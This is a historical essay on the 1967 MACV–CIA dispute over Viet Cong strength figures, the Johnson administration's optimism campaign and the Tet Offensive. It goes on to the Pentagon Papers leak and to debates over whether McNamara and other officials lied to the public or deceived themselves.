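Calculations of attrition started from the size of the enemy's forces, and by mid-1967 American officials disagreed about that number. MACV's official count, the order of battle, stood at 292,000 people on 15 May. Eight days later the CIA (1967) estimated that the true total was around half a million and might be higher. The two agreed fairly closely on the number of soldiers in regular units but disagreed about everybody else.

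### Who counted as the enemy

MACV sorted the enemy into four categories. The main and local forces, 115,000 strong, were full-time troops in battalions and companies, including the North Vietnamese regulars in the South. The administrative services, listed at 25,000, were headquarters staffs, medics, signallers and supply troops. The irregulars, listed at 113,000, belonged to the villages and hamlets. Some were guerrillas, who fought in squads and platoons and could operate away from home. The rest served in the self-defence forces, a part-time hamlet militia, or in the secret self-defence forces. The fourth category was the political cadres, listed at 39,000, who ran the communist administration, including its security and postal services.

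The CIA thought MACV's figure for the main and local forces was about right but its other three figures were badly out of date. George Allen, who had moved to the CIA and was now Carver's deputy, recalled that the number of irregulars still rested on a "guesstimate" his own team had made in Saigon early in 1962. The figure for political cadres dated from 1965 and left out the hamlets, where most of them were likely to be. MACV's count of the administrative services included fewer than a dozen provincial staffs and no district staffs, although the Viet Cong had 36 provinces and more than 200 districts.

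Sam Adams of the CIA pressed this harder than any other analyst. American troops had been capturing large numbers of enemy papers since the second half of 1965, and Adams searched them for Viet Cong records of their own strength. One document indicated that they had 330,000 irregulars in early 1966, nearly three times the official figure. By December 1966 he had concluded that the enemy had 600,000 people in all.

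Many of his colleagues agreed that MACV's count was far too low, though not all accepted his highest totals. Carver advised in January 1967 that the official total "should be raised, perhaps doubled". In a study that the command did not publish, MACV's own analysts had tentatively estimated 198,000 irregulars, almost exactly the CIA's figure.

The evidence was still shaky. Some of the captured records were themselves estimates, local officials may have inflated their numbers, and the same man could be both a political cadre and a militiaman. Ford, who knew Adams, thought Adams's findings were generally more accurate than other officers' but that Adams repeatedly hurt his case by overstating it.

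A higher count of enemy forces also undermined the claim that attrition was working. The CIA estimated that the communists could recruit up to 7,000 men a month in the South and had been sending up to about 6,800 a month from the North. Their losses might be approaching the combined total of nearly 14,000 but probably did not exceed it. The agency therefore doubted that the enemy had reached Westmoreland's cross-over point, and found it hard to see how an organisation of half a million could soon run short of replacements.

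### Why MACV would not accept a higher total

In April 1967 McNamara had asked the CIA for regular counts independent of the military. R. Jack Smith, who headed the agency's analysts, later acknowledged how this must have felt to the army in the field: "it was their war. They were the ones getting killed." MACV also relied heavily on estimates from South Vietnamese province chiefs and made little use of intercepted radio messages. But the records of that summer show that its commanders were mainly worried about publicity.

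General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, told Wheeler on 20 August that including the two kinds of self-defence force would raise the estimate to between 420,000 and 431,000. MACV had been giving reporters a total of about 299,000, and Abrams warned that newsmen would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher figure. MACV had been "projecting an image of success", he wrote, and he wanted the estimate to omit the self-defence forces entirely.

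Abrams had a point about the error, since the increase would come from better counting and not from new recruits. The CIA had also worried in May that readers would think the enemy had suddenly "ballooned". Its remedy was to explain that the allies had long been facing a larger enemy, but Abrams preferred to keep the smaller number.

In July Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen that he personally agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but could not accept it. "Our hands are tied," he said, because the command required a total of no more than 300,000.

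### How Carver settled the matter

Richard Helms, now director of the CIA, wanted one agreed set of figures for a formal estimate. When the analysts deadlocked, he sent Carver to Saigon in September with a team that included Adams. On 10 September Carver cabled that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders". The next day Komer, now head of the pacification programme under Westmoreland, lectured him for an hour about protecting the image of progress, and warned that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". General Phillip Davidson, MACV's intelligence chief, told Carver to take the command's figures or leave them. According to Allen, Komer also told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", because someone at the State Department would leak it.

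Carver then gave way, and on 13 September he cabled Helms a compromise he had worked out with Westmoreland. All the agencies accepted it the next day. They set the total at 249,000 and the political cadres at 85,000. They gave no number for the self-defence forces or the Assault Youth, a body of young people who carried supplies for the regular units.

Accounts still differ on whether Helms ordered this. Komer, Adams and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers all said that he did. Carver said that he had proposed the deal himself and told Helms what he was going to do. Helms did not remember sending an order, but Carver probably did not need one. Helms said in 1992 that Carver already knew his view, which was that they had to agree on something and that "it didn't mean a damn" which figures they chose.

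Helms chose not to fight partly because he was already in a more bitter quarrel with the military, defending the CIA's finding that the bombing was not seriously hampering the enemy. Carver's own team was also divided. The pressure on Helms fits the argument in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) that leaders who commit themselves to a controversial policy have strong reasons to make intelligence agencies support it. As in 1963, the CIA's senior officers overrode analysts who turned out to be closer to the truth. Allen was so angry that he considered resigning.

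### What the omission did to the total

The final estimate is dated 13 November. One archive catalogues it as the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). The table compares the estimate's figures with those from May.

| Category | MACV's count, May 1967 | CIA's view, May 1967 | Final estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 115,000 | 115,000, perhaps slightly low | 118,000 |
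| Administrative services | 25,000 | 75,000–100,000 | At least 35,000–40,000 |
| Irregulars | 113,000 | About 200,000 | 70,000–90,000 guerrillas; no figure for the self-defence forces |
| Political cadres | 39,000 | About 80,000 | Outside the military count |
| Total | 292,000 | About 500,000 | 223,000–248,000 |

Ford puts the estimate's total at no more than 208,000 because he adds only the regular forces and the guerrillas. With the administrative troops included, the upper end is almost the same as the figure Carver had accepted in Saigon.

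In a memorandum of 9 November, the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), Adams objected to leaving the militia out of the estimate. He cited a MACV draft study from September that put the self-defence forces at about 100,000 and the secret self-defence forces at 20,000. Adding these 120,000 people to the estimate gives 343,000 to 368,000, so leaving them out reduced the military count by about a third. Adding the 85,000 political cadres as well gives 428,000 to 453,000. MACV had drafted or accepted the figures behind this total, although it may count some people twice.

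Changing the categories also made the enemy appear to shrink. The May total included militia and cadres, but the November total did not. The estimate did state that the communists' full strength was "of course considerably greater" than the military figure, and that its categories differed from earlier ones. But these caveats were in the body of the paper, while the low numbers were in the conclusions, where a busy official would look first. Adams told Helms that the estimate "makes canyons of gaps, and encourages self delusion".

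### The argument for leaving out the militia

MACV's officers argued that the self-defence forces were part-time, hard to classify and poorly documented, and that they mattered little in the fighting. Komer called them "low-grade". Their position is reasonable for someone deciding how many American battalions the war required, since a total that counts a farmer guarding his hamlet at night the same as a soldier in a North Vietnamese division could also mislead. Smith thought it would have been "intellectually dishonest" to insist on the CIA's higher figure when the evidence for it was so soft.

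The CIA's officers in Saigon replied that part-time villagers did much of the work that uniformed, full-time troops did on the allied side. The CIA had noted in May that American forces in Vietnam had at least six service and staff personnel for every combatant, all counted in the published American totals. Carver defended the irregulars again in the autumn, telling the Pentagon that the Viet Cong "not infrequently" gave them combat tasks.

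Leaving militia out of the count of enemy forces also made attrition harder to measure, because dead militiamen could still end up in the body count. Counting them among the losses but not in the total would make the enemy seem to be running out of men much faster than they were.

MACV's timing also weakens its case. It had counted the self-defence forces among the irregulars for years, when the number was small and nobody was studying it, and decided that they had no military significance just as the number was about to rise. Komer did make the military argument privately in an August cable to Carver. But in the same cable he warned that counting the militia would cause a "ruckus" and widen the credibility gap, so his military reasons are hard to separate from his worry about publicity.

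### The optimism campaign

By August 1967 "stalemate" had become a contentious word in Washington. Campbell, who writes about myths in American journalism, quotes a front-page New York Times analysis from that month reporting that Johnson rejected the word and that almost all the Americans in Vietnam except the top officials used it. According to Daddis's *Johnson, Westmoreland and the "Selling" of Vietnam* (2017), Johnson had been trying to disprove the charge since April, when he brought Westmoreland home to report on the war's progress. In the autumn the administration greatly expanded this effort.

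Rostow ran the campaign in Washington through the Vietnam Information Group, which met weekly to discuss how to publicise American successes. Carver usually represented the CIA, with Allen as his substitute. *Lyndon Johnson's War Propaganda* (New York Times, 2017) quotes Allen's recollection of "surprisingly little concern about credibility". In September Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only favourable developments. Helms sent one with a covering note warning that it was not a true picture of the war, and by Allen's account Rostow removed the note before passing the list to Johnson.

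MACV supplied the statistics. On 11 November Westmoreland and Davidson, speaking on condition of anonymity, told reporters that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000 and that the communists were losing men faster than they could replace them. A CIA officer who had seen a draft of MACV's press statement called it one of the "greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village".

On 21 November Westmoreland, speaking under his own name, told the National Press Club in Washington, "We have reached an important point where the end begins to come into view." He said the enemy had been winning in 1965 but "today he is certainly losing", and that the enemy's hopes were "bankrupt". He listed the enemy's problems, including difficulty in recruiting and loss of control over the population. But the CIA's analysts judged in their estimate, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists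 for Fighting in South Vietnam*, that the communists could sustain a war of attrition for at least another year.

The campaign seems to have worked, at least for a while. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the United States and its allies were making progress in Vietnam rose from 35 per cent in July to 50 per cent in December. Reporters in Saigon remained doubtful, partly because General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the American forces around the capital, was quietly giving some of them a more realistic picture. Their colleagues in New York and Washington had more influence and were easier to persuade.

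### What the speakers believed

Some of the officers who produced the numbers knew they were too low. Hawkins had told Allen so in July. Hawkins and his former chief, General Joseph McChristian, later testified to it when Westmoreland sued CBS. The evidence about Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended MACV's figures against Carver, is weaker. Allen recalled Graham admitting that "of course" he had not believed the 300,000 figure, but Ford dates the admission to 1967 in one passage and 1984 in another. Graham also told Congress in 1975 that all the estimates, including MACV's, had been too high.

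Davidson is harder to judge. On 15 August he ordered his officers to make the figures for enemy combat strength show "a steady and significant downward trend". He probably did so because he believed that the enemy was weakening, but he had settled the answer before his analysts had done the work, so their figures could not be evidence for it.

Westmoreland probably also believed that the war was going his way. In January 1968 he was still saying that the enemy had resorted to "desperation tactics". However, according to the New York Times essay, he hesitated for months to put his name to the claim that the enemy was shrinking. The essay also notes that on 19 November 1967 he predicted only that some American troops might start to leave within two years, a cautious forecast if the enemy was as weak as he claimed. In spring 1967 he had told his superiors that the war could last five years with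 the forces he then had. His phrase "the end begins to come into view" was vague enough to be consistent with that estimate, but few listeners would have guessed that the war might last until 1972.

The Army's Chief of Staff, General Harold Johnson, told U.S. News & World Report that outside the two northernmost provinces the enemy's major forces had "already been largely broken up". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *General Westmoreland Says the "End Begins to Come Into View" in Vietnam*, he privately hoped that Westmoreland had not "dug a hole for himself", because "the platform of false prophets is crowded". These remarks don't prove that he lied, since he could have trusted the reports and still thought it unwise to make predictions from them.

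In March 1967 Carver had told Rostow there was a better than even chance that the insurgency would be visibly failing within about eighteen months. He had also wanted to raise the count of enemy forces, perhaps to double it. He could therefore have thought the public's general impression was correct while knowing that one of the main figures behind it was wrong.

### The warnings before Tet

The best evidence that senior officials deceived themselves is how they treated warnings. In November and December Bob Layton, an analyst at the CIA's Saigon station, sent Washington three papers predicting a nationwide enemy offensive. In the second, dated 8 December, he wrote that the offensive's outcome would probably "determine the future direction of the war". Carver forwarded this paper to Rostow a week later but told him not to treat it as the agency's considered view. The analysts at headquarters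 had been right about the enemy's numbers, but they wrongly expected Hanoi to continue a long war of attrition because that seemed to them the rational course.

The National Security Agency, which intercepted communications, issued a broad warning on 25 January. Weyand's worries persuaded Westmoreland to move some battalions back towards Saigon, and on 30 January Westmoreland cancelled the American ceasefire for Tet, the lunar new year holiday. These precautions probably saved the capital. But MACV's estimate of enemy strength had fallen further, to 225,000. Several years later, its intelligence officers raised the figure for that month to 287,000.

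### The offensive and public trust

In the first two days of the Tet Offensive, the communists attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals, most of its other large cities and almost every allied airfield. Fighters entered the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon. According to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, about 70,000 communist troops took part, and further waves of fighting followed in late April and August.

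On 2 February President Johnson told the country that the general uprising had failed and that he did not believe the communists would win a psychological victory. He also claimed that the government had known for several months that they planned "a massive winter-spring offensive". The claim did him little good. If it was true, he had let Westmoreland talk about the end coming into view without preparing anyone for the attack. Carver's treatment of Layton's paper suggests that Johnson was exaggerating, which would have been a poor answer to people who already doubted his word.

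The credibility gap had opened before Tet. In October 1967 Gallup found for the first time that more Americans thought sending troops to Vietnam was a mistake (46 per cent) than thought it was not (44 per cent). So when optimism rose by December, there was already considerable doubt about the war itself. After the offensive, on 12 March 1968, the anti-war candidate Eugene McCarthy won 42 per cent of the vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. One state's primary is a cruder measure of opinion than a national poll, but this was a remarkable result against a sitting president.

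The dispute over the militia also became public. On 19 March The New York Times reported that the CIA thought the enemy had been much stronger than officials had believed when the offensive began. It also reported that the cadres and hamlet irregulars Westmoreland had excluded from the count had played a major part in the attacks on the cities. Carver had privately suspected as much since 13 February, when he urged reopening the question.

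### "A very near thing"

Wheeler visited Saigon in late February. He publicly expressed confidence in Westmoreland, whose conduct of the war faced growing criticism, and told reporters that Johnson and the Joint Chiefs shared it, according to Time's *The War Critical Season*. He then gave Johnson a secret report on the offensive. "In short, it was a very near thing," he wrote. He judged that the Viet Cong controlled the countryside "to a large extent", were likely to recover quickly, and had "the will and the capability to continue". The enemy had put the South Vietnamese army on the defensive around the towns, according to *This Day In History*. Ford adds that Wheeler told the President the margin of survival had been "very very small indeed" in some places.

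Meanwhile, as Time noted when the Pentagon Papers came out in 1971, the administration's military and civilian leaders were describing Tet as an allied victory that had crippled the Viet Cong. Wheeler agreed with the public account that the communists had failed to overrun the country, but he contradicted it on how strong they still were and who held the countryside, which were the questions that mattered for how long the war would last.

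Wheeler was also asking for 206,756 more troops, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Others without that motive reached similar conclusions about the villages. After the offensive, the CIA judged that it would take a long and costly effort to regain the government's pre-Tet position. On 28 February, in *Impact of the VC winter-spring offensive*, Ellsberg (1968) called the earlier reports of pacified villages Potemkin villages and thought that the United States might eventually lose.

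Johnson may not have seen his public optimism as false. He wrote in his memoirs that the daily reports he received in March had made him more confident, and that gloom among well-informed people kept surprising him. After Wheeler's report, though, he must have known the case against that optimism.

### A military defeat that cost the government its credibility

Many officials at the time, and Ford later, considered Tet a military defeat for the communists, who suffered crippling losses, failed to set off a popular uprising and needed seven more years to win the war. On this point the official line was more accurate than Wheeler's prediction that the communists would recover rapidly.

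The offensive's defeat did not help the administration much, because officials had spent the autumn telling people that the enemy was too weak to do this. If Johnson had warned the public to expect a desperate attack, its defeat might have seemed to confirm that the war was going well. Instead, Americans judged the offensive against Westmoreland's speech of ten weeks earlier. Then The New York Times reported a leaked request for another 206,000 troops, and readers could reasonably ask why Westmoreland needed them if he had crippled the enemy.

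MACV's figures contradicted its claims of victory. By its count, about 77,000 communists had taken part in the offensive and its aftermath, and 38,600 had died. At the usual ratio of three wounded for every two killed, total casualties would have been about 96,500, more than the whole attacking force. When Johnson's elder advisers, the Wise Men, met again on 25 March, General William DePuy told them the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, the former Supreme Court justice, asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?" after comparing the casualties with MACV's estimate of enemy strength.

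Carver and the State Department's Philip Habib gave much bleaker briefings, and most of the Wise Men, who had supported the war in November, now advised Johnson to stop the bombing and seek negotiations. Johnson asked whether the briefers had "poisoned the well" and had DePuy and Carver repeat their presentations to him. On 31 March he announced a partial halt to the bombing and said he would not seek another term.

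## After 1971: did officials lie, or believe their own reports?

Ellsberg went to Vietnam in 1965 supporting the war and came home doubting it. After working on McNamara's study, he returned to RAND, which kept a copy, and became one of the few people to read all of it. In October 1969, he and Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, began photocopying it at night in the office of a Los Angeles advertising agency.

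### The RAND letter and the leak

That same month Ellsberg and five other RAND analysts made their doubts public legally, in an open letter to the press. They urged the United States to withdraw all its forces within a year, whatever Hanoi or Saigon did. The signers included Konrad Kellen, who had found little sign in the prisoner interviews that bombing would break the Viet Cong. They argued that the United States could not eliminate the enemy by military means without destroying Vietnam. They also thought officials had greatly exaggerated how much it mattered who ruled South Vietnam and how much damage leaving would do abroad. Ball had told Johnson much the same in 1965.

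The analysts wrote as individuals, and RAND's president let them do so even though the institute depended largely on Pentagon contracts. Some of their colleagues objected angrily. The letter showed the public that specialists with access to secret information thought the war could not be won. But it contained no secrets, so readers had to take the analysts' judgement on trust, and the government could answer with its own experts. The letter also did not cover what officials had believed when they made their decisions. Nixon rejected an immediate withdrawal in a televised speech in November.

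Ellsberg first tried to release the study through Congress. He gave parts of it to Senator Fulbright, who asked the Pentagon for an official copy, failed to get one and decided not to publish what he had. Early in 1971 Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan, by then at The New York Times, which began printing articles and documents on 13 June. Ellsberg kept back the volumes on secret diplomacy because he did not want to be accused of obstructing negotiations. The Nixon administration won a temporary court order stopping the Times, but The Washington Post and other newspapers began publishing too. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified a ban. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Russo with theft and espionage, but in May 1973 the judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary of the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

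### What readers thought the Papers proved

Critics of the war in Congress thought the Papers proved that officials had lied. Senator Frank Church said that the documents "secure Johnson's position as a liar", and Senator Charles Mathias said he was "worn down with outrage", according to Time. The Senate still rejected a proposal to cut off money for the war by the end of the year, by 55 votes to 42. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told him on 14 June that ordinary people would conclude "you can't trust the government". Ellsberg's former colleagues in the Defense Department were less interested in what he had revealed, and some crossed the street to avoid him.

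The Papers gave critics their best evidence about what the government had done, rather than what it expected. In December 1964 American aircraft began regular attacks on supply routes in Laos. The National Security Council prepared a false explanation in case one was shot down. Its instructions, quoted in Time, were that the government should "continue to insist that we were merely escorting reconnaissance flights".

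North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. Two days later the Navy reported another attack, which the Maddox's own commander called doubtful and which probably never happened. Johnson bombed North Vietnam, and Congress passed a resolution that he used as authority for the whole war. Officials did not tell Congress that South Vietnamese boats had raided two North Vietnamese islands shortly before the first attack, under a covert programme the Americans supported. McNamara later admitted that he had been wrong when he told senators that the Maddox's crew knew nothing of the raid. He accepted that the administration had misled Congress but denied that it had done so deliberately.

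The reviewer of his memoir in The New York Review of Books found this hard to take seriously, but the memoir contains some evidence in the administration's favour. In a telephone call on 14 July 1965, Johnson told McNamara that when they asked for the resolution "we had no intention of committing this many" ground troops. Johnson had no reason to deceive McNamara about that, so he could have misled Congress about the incident without having planned the land war for which he later used the resolution.

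The Papers were less conclusive about the war's prospects. Writers who had read the same documents, two of whom had helped produce them, drew different conclusions about what officials had expected.

### Four explanations

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, offered an explanation before the leak, in *The Bitter Heritage* (1967). He argued that at each stage officials had reasonably thought the latest commitment would be the last one necessary. Each commitment failed and led to another, until the country was in a land war that no president had wanted, which he called "a tragedy without villains". This is usually called the quagmire thesis. If it is right, officials were wrong about the war but did not lie about what they expected, so their private forecasts at the time of each decision should be hopeful and roughly match what they told the public.

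Schlesinger's evidence was strongest for the Kennedy years, when he worked in the White House. Kennedy's advisers received a stream of favourable reports in 1962, and McNamara was planning to bring most of the Americans home by 1965. Schlesinger's account, in which nobody knew the reports were wrong, also made the president he had served look better.

Ellsberg attacked the thesis in *The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine* (1971). He found that presidents had mostly been given pessimistic advice when they made their main decisions. In November 1961, for example, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs advised Kennedy that without substantial American forces the chances were probably sharply against saving South Vietnam. Kennedy sent advisers, helicopters and support units but no ground combat troops. Ellsberg concluded that presidents had followed two rules. They must not lose South Vietnam to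 communism before the next election, and they must not take drastic steps, such as sending combat troops or calling up the reserves, unless these were necessary to avoid losing it. These rules made presidents do the minimum, which produced a stalemate. He thought real optimism often came afterwards, once the new measures had averted a collapse.

A president who expects his policy only to postpone defeat can hardly say so publicly. On Ellsberg's account, a president's public statements would therefore be more optimistic than his private expectations every time he escalated, whether or not he enjoyed deceiving anyone. But Ellsberg inferred the rules he thought presidents followed from their choices, which might have had other causes. Kennedy may have doubted the advice he received in 1961, or thought that sending American soldiers would make things worse. Schlesinger replied in The New York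 Review of Books that autumn that ignorance and muddle explained more than foresight did.

Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon study, also rejected the quagmire thesis. He set out his argument in a 1971 article and developed it with the political scientist Richard Betts in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). Gelb and Betts agreed with Ellsberg that presidents and most of their senior advisers had usually known that their measures were not enough to win. But they put less weight on elections and more on the belief that the United States must not let South Vietnam fall, which Congress, the press and most of the public shared for years. Leaders persevered because they hoped that Hanoi would eventually give up if it saw that the Americans would not. The book's subtitle, *The System Worked*, meant that the government had done what its leaders asked of it, by preventing a communist victory for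 as long as they thought that essential. On this account, officials concealed poor odds but could sincerely tell the public that persistence might work.

Gelb and Betts allowed for periods of genuine optimism, so a few hopeful memoranda would not refute their thesis. This allowance makes the thesis realistic but rather hard to test. Gelb had also supervised the record he was interpreting and had worked for the officials whose judgement he was describing.

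The political philosopher Hannah Arendt was more interested in the officials' state of mind. In *Lying in Politics* (1971), she noted that the intelligence agencies had often been right but that their reports had little effect on decisions. She blamed public-relations men, who treated policy as a product to sell, and "problem-solvers", who were so fond of theories and calculations that they stopped looking at facts. Both groups were mainly concerned with America's image and with an audience at home.

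Arendt suggested that officials in Washington deceived themselves before they deceived the public. They deceived themselves especially about their ability to manage opinion, and were so confident of being believed that they paid no attention when they were not. She is often remembered as saying that the liars came to believe their own lies, and she did think this was the usual order, since a liar who persuades everyone around him has nobody left to correct him. If she is right about Washington, we would expect officials' private judgements to be detached from the evidence available to them, even in papers that the public would never see.

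### Three pairs of statements

Schlesinger, Ellsberg, and Gelb and Betts were mainly explaining why the war grew, but their explanations imply different things about what officials privately believed, and these can be checked against the dated record. The table gives two pairs of statements from McNamara and one pair from MACV.

| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | McNamara to Johnson: current trends would probably lead to a communist-controlled state | McNamara in Saigon: he was "optimistic" about progress in the coming year |
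| October–November 1966 | McNamara to Johnson: there was no reasonable way to end the war soon, and many more troops would not break the enemy's morale | McNamara in Texas: the build-up would slow, and the communists could not win militarily |
| August–November 1967 | Abrams to Wheeler: counting the militia would take the enemy total above 420,000 and spoil the "image of success" | Westmoreland and Davidson to reporters: enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000 |

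In December 1963 McNamara did not think that one more step would be enough, so the quagmire thesis does not fit him then. It fits the previous spring much better, when the Joint Chiefs, Harkins and the rewritten intelligence estimate all agreed with the President's hopeful speeches. Gelb and Betts are right that McNamara was not deceived. Ellsberg is only partly right, because by McNamara's own forecast Johnson was not yet doing enough to avoid defeat. Johnson was waiting to see what the new government in Saigon could do. Arendt's argument is little help here, because McNamara said one thing on the 20th and wrote nearly the opposite on the 21st, so he could tell them apart. His remark on the 20th was also probably meant for the generals in Saigon, whereas Arendt thought that officials lied chiefly to Americans.

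The 1966 pair is the best evidence for Gelb and Betts. McNamara told Johnson that the Americans should settle at a level of effort they could visibly keep up for years, so that Hanoi would see no point in waiting. That is almost exactly the hope Gelb and Betts described. Ellsberg could point out that McNamara announced a smaller build-up three days before the congressional elections, and that Johnson wanted to avoid calling up the reserves. The timing suggests that politics affected the announcement, but it does not show that politics determined the troop limit, for which McNamara had given Johnson a detailed military argument. The pair is a clear counterexample to Schlesinger's view, since McNamara was asking for more men while saying that they would not be enough.

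McNamara does not seem to have deceived himself in his private 1966 paper either, since it relied on the intelligence agencies' findings. He knew his reasons and misled the reporters by withholding them.

In 1967 Westmoreland agreed to drop the militia and the political cadres from the count of enemy forces, so he had good reason to know that the fighting alone did not explain the fall he announced in November. But Davidson probably ordered his staff to show a downward trend because he believed that the enemy was weakening. This is close to Arendt's reversed order, in which officials first sincerely believe something and then adjust the facts to it. It does not describe Colonel Hawkins, who told the CIA that its higher estimate was right and defended the lower one on orders.

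Gelb and Betts's account is weakest here, because several senior people, including Carver at the CIA, really expected the insurgency to be visibly failing before long. Ellsberg's thesis is about presidents and explains little about a military command's figures, although the optimism of 1967 did follow the rescue of 1965, as he would have expected. Westmoreland thought more troops would bring victory, which gives Schlesinger's account some support. But he told his superiors that victory might take two to five years, so he was not promising them one last step.

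These pairs are not a fair sample of the war, because they come from occasions when the private and public statements visibly differed. Schlesinger's quagmire thesis predicts that the two will usually agree, and a test using the spring of 1963 would have favoured it. Gelb and Betts give the best account of the senior civilians from December 1963 onwards, and Arendt gives the best account of some of the officers and White House staff who ran the 1967 campaign. Neither account is much help in understanding a false statement like the one prepared for Laos, which officials knew was untrue and expected to use.

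### When McNamara gave up on victory

The case for calling McNamara a liar depends partly on when he stopped believing in victory. He said little about the war in public for more than two decades after leaving the Pentagon. In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong", and that he had backed the war with less and less hope until the end of 1965. Westmoreland's request for 200,000 more men that November was a "shattering blow", and in Saigon he found that the American presence "rested on a bowl of jelly". A week after the request, he offered Johnson what he called a "bleak choice" between a compromise and a larger war. His doubts eased briefly in July 1967, when a visit to Saigon persuaded him that the Americans were making progress, as The New York Review of Books noted.

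The CIA historian Harold Ford thought that McNamara had doubted earlier. In *Revisiting Vietnam*, Ford pointed to McNamara and Bundy's warning to Johnson in January 1965 that existing policy could lead only to "disastrous defeat". He saw a gulf between their "inner doubts" and the "outer confidence" they kept up for more than two years. But they were describing a policy of limited help and leaned towards using more military power, so the warning does not necessarily show that they had given up on winning.

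Ford was more persuasive about what McNamara had left out. In his memoir, McNamara presented the CIA's estimators as confirming the domino theory in June 1964, but he omitted their judgement that no country except possibly Cambodia would quickly fall to communism after South Vietnam and Laos. He attributed doubts about bombing to the CIA alone, though an interagency panel that included military intelligence officers had expressed them that November. He also left out a war game that the Joint Chiefs ran in the spring of 1964. According to William Sullivan, a diplomat, the game ended in an imaginary 1970 with 500,000 American troops in Vietnam, a stalemate and draft riots at home.

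These warnings made the outcome easier to foresee than the memoir suggests. They are weaker evidence of what McNamara himself thought, because he may not have seen or believed them. Ford conceded that he did not know whether McNamara had seen one of the most sceptical studies, a State Department-led review of bombing. Ford had taken part in both that review and the November working group, so he was defending advice he had helped to give.

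He also described how McNamara came to rely on the CIA. In August 1966 the agency gave McNamara a study he had requested, *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*, which found that the bombing was unlikely to reduce Hanoi's ability to support the war. General Bruce Palmer, later Westmoreland's deputy, thought the study did much to change McNamara's views, but it can't have started the change, because McNamara had already told McNaughton in April that he longed to order the troops home.

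In the *Conclusion* of her 2019 book, Basha i Novosejt dated the decisive turn to April 1966. She also quoted an oral history, only recently declassified, in which McNamara doubted that he had "ever believed" an ordinary military victory could be achieved. She thought the evidence tended to support him. McNaughton's diary supports her account for 1965. McNaughton divided officials into those who wanted to make the enemy back down, like Rusk, those who wanted to "fight hard and bargain out", like McNamara, and those who wanted to withdraw with the best available excuse, like himself. Privately, McNamara and McNaughton would accept communists in a coalition government in Saigon. Around the end of 1965, McNamara told Johnson that military action alone would be "suicide".

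McNamara's "ever" is harder to accept. In July 1962 he planned the withdrawal of American troops around Harkins's forecast of success. He may have meant that he never expected American forces to win the war for the South Vietnamese, which would fit both 1962 and 1965. He was also looking back on a disaster, and it was more comfortable to remember being sceptical from the beginning than being fooled.

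The newest biography gives an earlier but less precise date than April 1966. Taubman and Taubman (2025), in *Excerpt from 'McNamara at War'*, wrote that "as early as 1965" McNamara had stopped believing the war could be won militarily. Reviewers have disagreed about what this means.

The economist Boris Begović (2026), in *War, Lies, and Exceptionalism*, cited McNamara's testimony that he was sure by the middle of 1965, or perhaps later that year, that the war could not be won militarily. Begović concluded that McNamara then lied to the public for at least two and a half years. McNamara left office at the end of February 1968, so the lying would have begun by August 1965. But on 20 July 1965 he told Johnson that his programme stood a good chance of an acceptable outcome, so he would have had to change his mind within weeks or been misleading Johnson too. Begović's example of a lie is McNamara's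 remark that the United States had "stopped losing the war". That is a poor example, because McNamara gave Johnson even odds of a stand-off the next day.

The historian Robert Rakove reported in Alta Journal that McNamara believed his doubts had crystallised by the end of 1965 at the latest, but Rakove found it hard to detect real optimism in him before then. Mark Moyar, a military historian who thinks the United States could have won, wrote in the Washington Free Beacon's *In the Mind of McNamara* that the disenchantment began in November 1965. He argued that McNamara had until then trusted academic theories of limited war, which held that small doses of force would persuade Hanoi not to escalate, and that a surge of North Vietnamese troops contradicted them. McNamara's trust in these theories explains why he could be gloomy about South Vietnam and still recommend bombing and troops. Moyar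 wrongly called the Taubmans the first historians to use McNaughton's diary, which Basha i Novosejt had quoted at length six years earlier.

Some reviews treat McNamara's doubts as knowledge that the war was unwinnable. The Spectator's *Did Robert McNamara know Vietnam was unwinnable?* (2025) says that in private "he knew", and that he left the government shortly after an anti-war protester burned himself to death below his window. But the protester, Norman Morrison, died in November 1965, and McNamara stayed for another 27 months. Asian Review of Books' *McNamara at War* says he told Americans throughout that they were winning. He said misleading things in those years, but in his best-documented statements, from November 1965 and November 1966, he claimed only that the communists could not win, and he believed it.

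Much of the disagreement comes from treating several of McNamara's changes of mind as one. There is good evidence that he stopped expecting a military victory by late November 1965, when he told Johnson in writing that even 400,000 men would not guarantee success. By April 1966 he wanted to leave, and in May 1967 he advised Johnson to settle for less than victory. Yet he never advised Johnson simply to get out, and he kept hoping that a stalemate would produce a settlement.

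That hope kept many of his public statements from being outright lies, but it is a weaker defence of the troop increases. McNaughton told him that one of his greatest errors had been to keep recommending more soldiers as a bargaining lever when the government was not bargaining. McNamara told McNaughton that each time they had hoped the new deployment would make a compromise possible, but Rusk had always held out for the Viet Cong's complete surrender. After a few such rounds, McNamara had little reason to expect a different result from the next one, and the public did not know he saw the reinforcements this way.

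### What the Pentagon Papers alone cannot settle

Readers in 1971 could not have told from the Papers when McNamara became disillusioned, because his most revealing remarks are not in them. The April 1966 outburst comes from McNaughton's diary, and the "suicide" warning comes from Johnson's telephone recordings. Basha i Novosejt calls the written record "incomplete by design". McNamara's officials wrote with possible leaks in mind, and he boasted to Johnson that almost everyone who worked for him was "in the dark" about Vietnam.

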